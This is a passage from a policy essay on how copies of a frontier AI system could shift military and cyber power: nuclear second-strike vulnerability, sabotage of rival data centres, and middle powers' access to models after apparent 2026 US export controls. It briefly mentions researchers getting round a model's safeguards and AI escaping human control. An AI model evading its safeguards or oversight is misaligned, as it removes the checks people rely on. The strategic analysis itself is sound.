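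*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyber weapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat nuclear forces, leaving its rivals defenseless. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to reach, since a state only has to beat its rivals' conventional forces or cripple the systems that support them.

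Even if the copies produced excellent weapon designs within months, the adversary would still have to build them.

### From designs to weapons

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon describes what it takes to turn a design into a working weapon. A brilliant idea for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of small production decisions, and then the armed forces have to learn to use it. People disagree about these decisions, and each person knows only part of what matters. Fearon therefore thinks the most important military effect of AI may be to make some country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's, an advantage that would depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

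*Against racing to AGI* cites similar doubts from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They think a country is rather unlikely to turn a lead in AI into military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose one side has A units that each destroy a enemy units an hour, and the other has B units that each destroy b. If every unit can fire at any enemy, the first side loses b × B units an hour and the second loses a × A. They are evenly matched when both lose the same share of their force each hour, which happens when:

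**a × A² = b × B²**

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows in proportion to the quality of its units and the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Ten times as many units can therefore offset a hundredfold advantage in quality per unit. If 100 advanced drones met 1,000 ordinary ones and each advanced drone was 50 times as effective, the ordinary drones would win with about 700 left.

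The law makes the Gulf War look less conclusive as evidence. In a hypothetical battle with 3,000 tanks on each side, if one side lost 31 tanks and the other lost all 3,000, the winner's tanks would be about 49 times as effective as the loser's. The loser could have evened the odds with seven times as many tanks. In the real war, aircraft destroyed many of the Iraqi tanks, so the losses are a poor measure of how good the tanks were. The coalition had also spent years building its better weapons before the war, whereas an adversary with a lead in AI might have only designs for such weapons.

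However, the square law applies only when units can find and fire at any enemy. If they fight one against one, or fire blindly into an area, ten times the units offset only a tenfold advantage in quality. The law also ignores surprise, terrain and supplies. A cyber attack that grounded 1,000 drones would make their number irrelevant. Still, numbers seem likely to matter in future wars. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass, along with deception, local initiative and resistance to cyber attack.

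Aschenbrenner answers that robots could build the factories too. He considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots do physical work. If a country grew at 30% a year and a rival of the same size grew at 3%, its economy would be ten times as large as the rival's after a decade. Under the square law, that could offset a hundredfold advantage in quality. But after three years it would be only twice as large, and the rival would have had time to notice the new factories.

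Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. His argument doesn't depend on robots, because so much of the cost is for office work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22%. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even if its parts cost only a few thousand.

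The companies' accounts alone don't support a tenfold cost cut. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the rockets would still cost 31 to 51% as much as they do now, because that share of spending goes on production. For the rockets to cost a tenth as much, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80%. Cheaper components could provide some of that, and Pimpale expects larger savings on defence products, which involve more paperwork. But the adversary would still have to pay for materials, fuel and technicians.

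### What protects a nuclear power

A nuclear state has a second strike if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with terrible damage. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population but is quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Today, a stronger enemy could win every battle and still have its own cities destroyed. The outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers therefore depends heavily on which side cares enough to run the greater risk of nuclear war.

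In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and some submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that might detect a submarine's wake. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which he says could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. But the defender could jam the sensors,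 play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real submarines close to home. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% each, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one escapes, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

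Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI may do better against these, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A system that sifted through them could greatly shrink the area the attacker would have to bombard. Even without an equally good AI system, the defender could respond by covering roads with netting, building decoy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

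Missile defence is difficult because a missile fired between the United States and Russia or China arrives in less than 30 minutes. In that time, the defender may have to track hundreds of missiles, tell warheads from decoys and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

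Building more missiles has also been cheaper than building the interceptors to stop them. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. His better argument is that an attacker only has to stop the missiles that survive its first strike. Even then, the victim might have other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities.

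Winter-Levy thinks cyber attacks on command networks are the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, and copies of the AI could search for flaws in any they could reach. A successful attack might delay the order to retaliate while missiles destroyed the submarines and trucks. But states can cut their most sensitive systems off from other networks, and some have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch missiles automatically if it detected signs that the leadership was gone.

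Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, because doing so might look like the start of a nuclear war. A hundred thousand copies could run millions of simulations, but if they all relied on the same guesses about secret enemy systems, the results could all be wrong in the same way. Fearon doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of untested steps all have to work. He has no answer to a system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he notes that other dangers might then matter more than nuclear weapons.

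AI could also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception and so preserves deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same kind of machine among the weapons that could upset the nuclear balance. Both could be right, since such a machine could hide an attacker's preparations as well as a defender's submarines.

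### When a partial or brief advantage might be enough

An attacker might not insist on destroying every weapon. Many academic experts argue that if AI helped the United States destroy 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal, the remaining 10% would still be devastating. But Winter-Levy explains that American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who thought this way might risk an attack that the academics would call mad, or at least make more believable threats.

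Rapid AI progress could also leave a nuclear power exposed for a time. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. Rivals would be able to see new sensors across the oceans and start on countermeasures. But they might not notice if a country became much better at analysing the images and signals it already collected. Something similar but less extreme happened between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

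A very fast advance would make such periods more dangerous, but armed forces would still need time to test a new system and change their plans. A president would also have to risk the country's cities by trusting that the system had found every enemy weapon. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept such an attack.

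Fear of a disarming strike could do harm even if nobody attempted one. States might build more warheads, or authorize junior officers to launch missiles if an attack cut them off from their leaders. These steps would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of accidental war.

### How far ahead would the owner have to be?

*Against racing to AGI* suggests that the owner could not dominate a rival that was only slightly behind. If so, the owner would need a large lead, which may be hard to get. If each further advance in AI takes more computing power and data, catching up will be easier than pulling ahead. Followers can also learn from the leading model's answers or steal the model. The paper acknowledges that AI systems that improved their own algorithms could widen the gap quickly if each improvement made the next one easier.

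Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the figures in the fourth section. Suppose the leader needed a 20-year lead in weapons technology, the lower end of Aschenbrenner's estimate for the Gulf War. To gain that lead within seven months, it would have to do weapons research about 34 times as fast as before. It would also have to build the weapons before the follower's research sped up.

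An adversary that stole an advanced AI system would start with no lead over the developer, which would still have the original and probably a newer version and more chips. Stealing an American model therefore couldn't by itself give the adversary a decisive advantage over the United States. It could give the adversary a very large lead over a country with no comparable system, unless the developer's government shared one.

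### Stopping a rival before it is too late

A state that expects a rival to gain complete dominance has a reason to attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a country racing towards superintelligence risks war with other great powers unless those powers don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. A project this large would be hard to hide, and if rivals have a real chance of winning, the country can't count on winning. The paper suggests a threatened state might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping its rival would not answer with a full nuclear strike. It concludes that both sides would be better off if neither raced, but each would hold back only if it trusted the other to do the same, so they would need a way to check that neither was racing.

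Hendrycks and colleagues want to use a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage the AI project of any state that made a bid for dominance. The rivals could begin with spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it only if everything else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because nobody can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the stand-off stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to each kind of action, build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections.

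The plan would work better against training than against copies already running. An attack on a training centre could delay a new model but would not delete finished weights stored elsewhere. A cluster of 1,000 chips could run more than a thousand copies on less than a megawatt, so an adversary could spread its copies across many ordinary buildings. Pimpale also thinks sabotage has to come early, because a rival with a large enough lead will already have trained the systems it needs.

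The editors of the RAND collection, discussing a chapter by Karl Mueller, also note that many cyber attacks and acts of sabotage could stay covert, which makes them harder to deter by threatening punishment. A government might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack. Fearon questions whether such risks are worth taking, arguing that if nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, a rival's lead is not dangerous enough to justify extreme measures. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making the AI industry better able to withstand attacks, so that rivals have less to gain from them. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, so a government could not fully follow both plans.

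The leading country could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A little more reassurance might be enough to keep rivals from starting a war, since they may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them.

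Promises become less believable as the stakes grow. A government that publicly promised restraint would damage its reputation by breaking its word, but it might accept that in exchange for lasting dominance. A later government might also want different things. The paper therefore discusses steps that would make such an attack very difficult or impossible, whatever a future government wanted. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide AI models, and hardware that prevents certain uses. Some of the more effective ideas would need technology that doesn't exist yet. An aggressive state could also pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to attack, so in this report's scenario, other countries would need more than promises from the adversary.

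### Nuclear powers, their allies and everyone else

A nuclear power with well-hidden weapons could probably prevent an invasion of its homeland, but an adversary might still seize territory that the defender did not consider vital, or attack its networks in ways too limited to justify nuclear retaliation. A breakthrough in submarine detection would threaten Britain's deterrent more than Russia's or China's, because Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

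An ally under a nuclear guarantee depends on another government's willingness to risk its own cities. Fearon argues that the side that cares more has the advantage in a crisis. If he is right, an ally has less protection than a country with its own weapons, because its protector probably cares less about the ally's survival than about its own. The guarantee is probably most convincing against an open invasion. It would help much less if the ally's power grid failed for a week and the adversary denied responsibility. The ally would also have reason to worry if AI made its protector's second strike look less certain.

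A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a protector could lose to an adversary whose military dominance was only below the nuclear level. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, though drones also helped Ukraine hold back Russia. If both sides had advanced AI, he would expect it to favour the defender, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. A country without the system would benefit less.

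Defeating a country's army is easier than governing the country afterwards. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but after years of fighting it still could not impose its political aims. However, AI surveillance might make resistance harder to organise than it was in either war. The owner also might not need to occupy the country if it could shut down the power grid and ports until the government gave in.

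## How exposed are countries without the technology?

Few countries have a frontier model, but those without one would not all be equally helpless against an adversary with a hundred thousand copies. Their exposure depends on four things they may lack:

1. a frontier model of their own
2. enough chips to run one
3. assured access to someone else's model, meaning access that neither the company nor its government can withdraw at will
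4. people and institutions able to act on what the copies find

A country can work around some of these gaps. If it has chips, it can download an open-weight model, and if it has assured access to a system run by others, it doesn't need its own model or chips. But it can't do without the people and institutions, because a ministry that can't install patches gains little from learning about more software flaws.

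The table compares a supplier of key equipment, a large economy that rents access, and a poorer state with little of either.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | None | None under its own control | None |
| Chips | Some | Some | Very few |
| Assured access | No, but it has something to bargain with | No, though one government body tests new models early | No |
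| People and institutions | Strong | Strong, with weak spots such as old hospital computers | Fewer specialists and less money |

Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands influence over countries that do build frontier models. But its government would need months to turn that influence into access to those models, and the machines would not help during a power grid failure.

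The United Kingdom is an unusual case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the country's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test let the government measure the danger, but did not give it the means to run thousands of copies to protect every hospital. In 2017 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier, but the hospitals had not installed it everywhere.

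Kenya belongs to an international network that shares information about AI risks, but it lacks the bargaining power of fellow members such as the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Kenyans make many everyday payments through one mobile-money service, M-Pesa, so a single successful attack could do a lot of damage. A poorer country usually has fewer computer systems to attack, and a hostile state may have little reason to attack them, but criminals with a downloaded model need no strategic reason. The poorest states are worse placed than Kenya. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* notes that middle powers, unlike the least developed nations, have working economies and bureaucracies to adapt.

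None of the three has many chips. According to figures in *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, all countries except the United States and China had a combined share of only about 10% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025.

### How allies lost access in June 2026

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos Preview, had 12 named launch partners, mainly American technology companies and banks. OpenAI later gave the European Commission access to its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but most governments had access to neither model. By late May, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a small group of American firms had gained a two-month head start with the most capable model.

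Anthropic then announced that it would extend access to Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) counts fifteen partner countries and includes governments among the recipients. Less than two weeks later, the US government cut off the recipients' access.

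According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect at once and Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone.

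The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

Reports differ on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after that, largely because some describe the law and others describe who had access. The legal restriction ended. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence. But as of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for the approved American organisations and was still working with the government to widen access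 to other partners at home and abroad. In its update the next day, Anthropic said access to both models "is now restored" but did not mention the foreign partners.

The European Commission was still waiting for access to Mythos. On 1 July a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was looking forward to more talks about getting the model and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Commission therefore seems never to have had Mythos, although NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* lists it among the international users of Mythos 5 whose position was undefined.

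Project Glasswing's expansion continued in July, though the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Writing in October, Winter-Levy and his co-authors say the government had removed its restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI, having earlier pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic agreed, in return for the lifted controls, to work with the government on how it releases future models, according to Lutnick's letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said of its own case that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

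The episode shows that a friendly government can remove a country's access within a day, for reasons unrelated to that country. A foreign bank partway through checking its software with Mythos 5 would have had to stop. But the June episode involved an ally withdrawing a service, and no adversary used copies of it to attack anyone. The interruption to Fable 5 lasted 19 days and affected Americans too, and the order did not cover less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The episode also doesn't show whether the US government would refuse a model to an ally whose power grid was already failing.

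*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes two wartime cases in which companies withheld satellite services. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink service in the area. In 2026 Planet Labs, an American company, withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. In both cases the customer lost the service because the fighting had made it valuable. A country that relied on rented copies of an AI system for its defence could lose access to them for the same reason.

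### Four possible futures

The harm from losing the best model depends on how good the next best one is. Winter-Levy and his co-authors build their framework on this idea. It has two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible worlds.

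They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". Judging by the names of the other three, "Transform or Die" seems to combine fast progress with a small gap, "Tiered Access" slow progress with a large gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small gap.

The framework acknowledges that the two variables are connected. The same delay leaves a country further behind when progress is fast. Suppose the best freely available model is always four months behind the best closed one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every year, the free model can handle tasks about 79% as long as the closed one. If that length doubles every four months, the free model can handle tasks only half as long.

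Countries without the technology have the most reason to fear helplessness in Chokepoint World, a scenario in which more computing power brings dramatic gains, developers have learned to block distillation and protect their research, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. No cheap substitute comes close to the best systems. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect the US government to restrict those systems more and more tightly as their military uses grow, which would divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it.

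However, if developers can stop distillation and keep their secrets, China falls further behind along with the middle powers, and any hostile third country would find it harder to get the system. A middle power would be nearly helpless against whoever had the model, but that would probably be the United States, an ally of many middle powers. The duplication scenario would then happen only if that ally turned hostile or someone stole the weights.

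If AI progress is fast and the gaps between countries are small, many adversaries could run strong models, but so could their targets. Exposure would depend mostly on chips and on how quickly institutions could repair their systems. Slow progress is safer whether the gaps are small or large, because it gives a country time to fix its old software before the next model finds new flaws in it.

Analysts disagree about whether the leading country's advantage will grow. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the best system will also improve fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford University's institute for international studies, argues that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads. Chinese models have lagged by an average of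 about seven months since 2023, but that doesn't settle which view is right.

Government policy could widen the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American developers held new models back for longer safety tests, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and the true gap might grow. Allies would also wait longer for the models. An American executive order of June 2026 already asks developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release.

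### Building a model together

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has proposed that allied democracies build a frontier model together. In an interview recorded in June 2026, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that, but their finance ministries would have to commit the money before anyone knew whether it would work. Reed, who conducted the interview, notes that Leicht expects several of his own proposals will never happen.

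Separate national projects look much weaker. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, though a group could preserve some independence. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises against national models because almost all middle powers are so far behind in infrastructure. Chatham House compares the €20 billion the European Union is spending on a network of "AI Factories" with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, a single American data-centre programme.

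The argument that a state-funded attempt would fail rests partly on how fast the leading developers advance. If a leader's stock of chips grew as fast as the world's, a project that started with a tenth as many chips as the leader and bought no more would have about 3% as many a year later. The project would also have to compete with open-weight models, which are free to download. If those stay four months behind the best models, a state project that ended up six months behind would have spent billions on a model worse than the free ones.

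Chinese developers are the best counterexample, since they have stayed fairly close to the frontier with far less computing power. A well-run shared project might do the same. But Chinese developers already publish strong open-weight models, so matching them would add little unless they stopped publishing. A shared model would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, where free alternatives are poor. But its builders could learn much less from the leader's answers there and would have to do most of the research themselves.

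### Keeping chips and a model in reserve

A country could more cheaply build data centres at home and store an open-weight model for emergencies. The file is free, and nobody can take it back. Based on the figures given earlier for OpenAI's fleet, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could run at least 1,650 copies and would draw less than a megawatt. The government could let universities use the chips in ordinary times and take them over in a crisis.

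The copies would be about four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks, by the UK institute's estimate. A government that downloaded a model once and never replaced it would fall further behind every month. Its engineers would also need to practise using the model, because if they first run it on the night of an attack, they will probably spend much of that night getting it to work.

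Gupta's broader objection is that building at home still takes foreign chips, models and cloud services. That is true, but some kinds of dependence are more urgent than others. Installed chips keep running after an ally stops selling them, whereas rented copies of an AI system stop as soon as the ally withdraws access. A foreign model may also carry its makers' assumptions or hidden faults, and a defence ministry can't easily check for either.

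Data centres are also targets. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A country facing a neighbour with missiles would do better to spread its chips over several sites.

Countries that delay securing chips and access to AI may get worse terms later. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes how a government in this position could end up hurriedly accepting Chinese-built AI infrastructure and the political dependence that comes with it.

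### Bargaining for access

A country that can't build the best model might still make itself too useful to cut off. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think holding a chokepoint in the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, also recommends specialising in one part of the chain.

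ASML is the obvious example of leverage, but the Netherlands would find it difficult to use. If it stopped exports, chip factories would keep running the machines they had, so the pressure would build slowly while ASML lost sales immediately. ASML also makes light sources for its most advanced machines in California, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. Few other countries have comparable leverage, and the rest can't acquire it quickly. Taiwan, which Winter-Levy and his co-authors cite as a success, was already investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

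Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a future in which AI makes the United States overwhelmingly dominant, perhaps producing 99% of the world's output. It suggests that democratic allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea help the United States against China and secure continued access to AI and military technology in return. It admits that securing this access would be hard, since it is unclear what the United Kingdom could do if the United States refused.

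Leicht's *Roadmap* calls for an ally to contribute something so valuable that the stronger country can't exploit the ally's dependence. In *Import Imperatives* he recommends importing frontier AI under a framework agreed in advance, because a country that waits until it badly needs AI will have to take whatever terms it can get.

The first evidence is discouraging. In late June 2026 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. They had no guarantee of access to frontier models, which Washington was still restricting. The United States could also ask for more in return for access. Its planned talks with the EU cover AI models and chips, and Regnier has already said that European legislation "is not up for negotiation".

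Washington has not settled on a policy for sharing American AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, said on his company's podcast that one group there wants to spread it as widely as possible and another wants to hold back the most powerful models. According to NDTV, he favours spreading it and admits that his side is losing.

A promise of access to the AI system resembles a nuclear guarantee, since both depend on another government's decision in a crisis. Access should be easier to grant, because lending an ally ten thousand copies doesn't put the lender's cities at risk. But the lender might want the chips that run those copies for its own defence, or fear that the adversary would steal the model from its ally. A firm agreement could reserve a fixed amount of computing power on the ally's soil, though the lender would probably insist on being able to shut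 it off.

### The case for cooperation

Chatham House thinks middle powers should rely less on such bargains and more on one another. It accepts that siding with the United States or China has merit, because both are likely to keep their lead in cyber AI. A country might offer public data, energy or special treatment in return for investment. But an alliance doesn't guarantee access to the newest model in a crisis, and new data centres do little for cyber defence. Chatham House published this argument on 3 June, and the export controls bore it out nine days later.

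It proposes turning the existing network on AI risks into one that can respond to a crisis, with shared warnings and teams that can cross borders to help. Governments would also set up information-sharing groups with companies and arrange emergency channels in places such as Switzerland or Singapore. As a bloc, they could appeal to AI companies' interest in having customers' trust and in avoiding a collapse that would hurt everyone.

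When a researcher found a switch that stopped the 2017 worm from spreading, his discovery protected computers far beyond the country where he worked. A warning from one government could likewise protect others if an adversary used the same flaw against several countries. It would help much less against an attack designed for one country's tax system. Sharing also cannot give the group a model that none of its members has.

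Cooperation is still at an early stage. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models in the autumn of 2026. Norway and Finland led the group, which includes Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United Kingdom did not sign, though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that the country would lead on a global agreement. The group's statement does not commit any member to lend chips or engineers in an emergency. Members with different allies may also disagree about whom they are defending against.

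### Running defensive copies now

Countries can also use whatever copies they can get today to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone attacks it. They don't need guaranteed future access, because the repairs remain after access ends. A foreign utility that used Mythos for only ten days in June would still have kept every fix it made in that time.

Searching code for flaws costs much less than building a model. The search should start with national and local systems that foreign defenders never see, such as tax software or the programs that control a water company's equipment. An open-weight model run on government machines suits the most sensitive code, because no foreign company would see the results.

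The main difficulty is a shortage of people to make repairs. Without them, extra copies of the model will mostly lengthen the list of known flaws awaiting repair, and adversaries could exploit that list if they stole it. A model several months behind the adversary's will also miss some of the flaws that the adversary finds.

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom could hire more engineers and replace old equipment if they chose to spend the money. Kenya might need outside help with both. A country in its position would probably benefit more from a shared team of engineers who could install repairs than from joining a project to build a frontier model.

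## How do analysts weigh probability against consequences?

Analysts usually compare an unlikely disaster with a likelier but smaller one by multiplying each one's probability by the damage it would do. For the duplication scenario, the result depends mostly on the chance that the copies would give the adversary a decisive advantage, which nobody knows how to measure. Many therefore look for defences that would be worth having whatever that chance is.

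### Multiplying the steps

A probability multiplied by a loss is called an expected loss. For one adversary over a fixed period, say ten years, the calculation is:

**expected loss = P(obtains the system) × P(runs it at scale) × P(gains a decisive advantage) × P(uses it against others) × loss**

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a decisive advantage includes the chance that other countries find no counter in time. The chance of use is separate because a state could gain such an advantage and never attack.

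In an invented example, the four probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss would be $1 trillion. The product of the probabilities is 0.003, so the expected loss is $3 billion.

With the other estimates fixed, lowering the chance of a decisive advantage to 0.01 reduces the overall probability to 0.0003 and the expected loss to $300 million. Raising it to 0.5 increases them to 0.015 and $15 billion, fifty times as much. Judging by their arguments, Aschenbrenner would choose a figure near the top of this range and Fearon one near the bottom, at least for an attack on a nuclear power. The right figure would be much lower for Russia than for a country without nuclear weapons or a strong ally.

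### Why the steps have to be estimated together

The steps affect one another, so analysts can't ask separate experts about theft, chips and foreign policy and then multiply their answers. If the adversary downloads an open-weight model, its chance of obtaining the system is close to 1, but its targets can download the same model, so a decisive advantage becomes much less likely. If it steals closely guarded weights, it is probably a state with plenty of chips, so it is more likely than most thieves to run the model at scale.

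Multiplying separate estimates can also give the wrong answer when two steps share a cause. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI improves abruptly, and an adversary running the system at scale has a 19% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 38% chance of being willing to attack. In the second, AI improves gradually, and the chances are 1% and 2%. The averages are 10% and 20%, as in the worked example. But an adversary that gains a decisive advantage almost always does so in the abrupt future, where it is also more likely to attack. It would therefore attack about 36% of the time, which makes the overall probability 0.0054 instead of 0.003.

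### Which steps have forecasts?

Forecasters have paid most attention to when human-level AI will arrive. In January 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as a 50% chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. The survey predates every model that found flaws for Project Glasswing, so the 2047 estimate may be too late.

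The adversary also may not need AI that can do everything. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, uses the term "spiky AI" for systems that are extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyber security, and ordinary in others. An adversary that only wanted to break into power grids could use such a system long before 2047.

For theft, RAND's security levels indicate which attackers a laboratory could probably stop, but not the chance of a theft in any one year. The lack of a confirmed theft also does little to help analysts estimate the risk. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that someone has already stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks only one such theft in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 28%.

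Analysts can count chips and power stations, so their estimates of the chance of running the system at scale depend less on opinion. A decisive advantage is much harder to forecast. Pavel and colleagues describe futures in which one country gains enormous power, but say these are not predictions. Pruet and colleagues also avoid predicting when AI will reach particular abilities. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how human-level AI would affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when it will arrive. None of these works gives a numerical probability that the owner would attack.

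Another well-known figure from Grace's survey can't stand in for any of the four probabilities. Bengio notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of those surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Such outcomes include disasters in which AI escapes human control, but not a war in which one country is conquered and everyone else is spared.

### What divides the experts?

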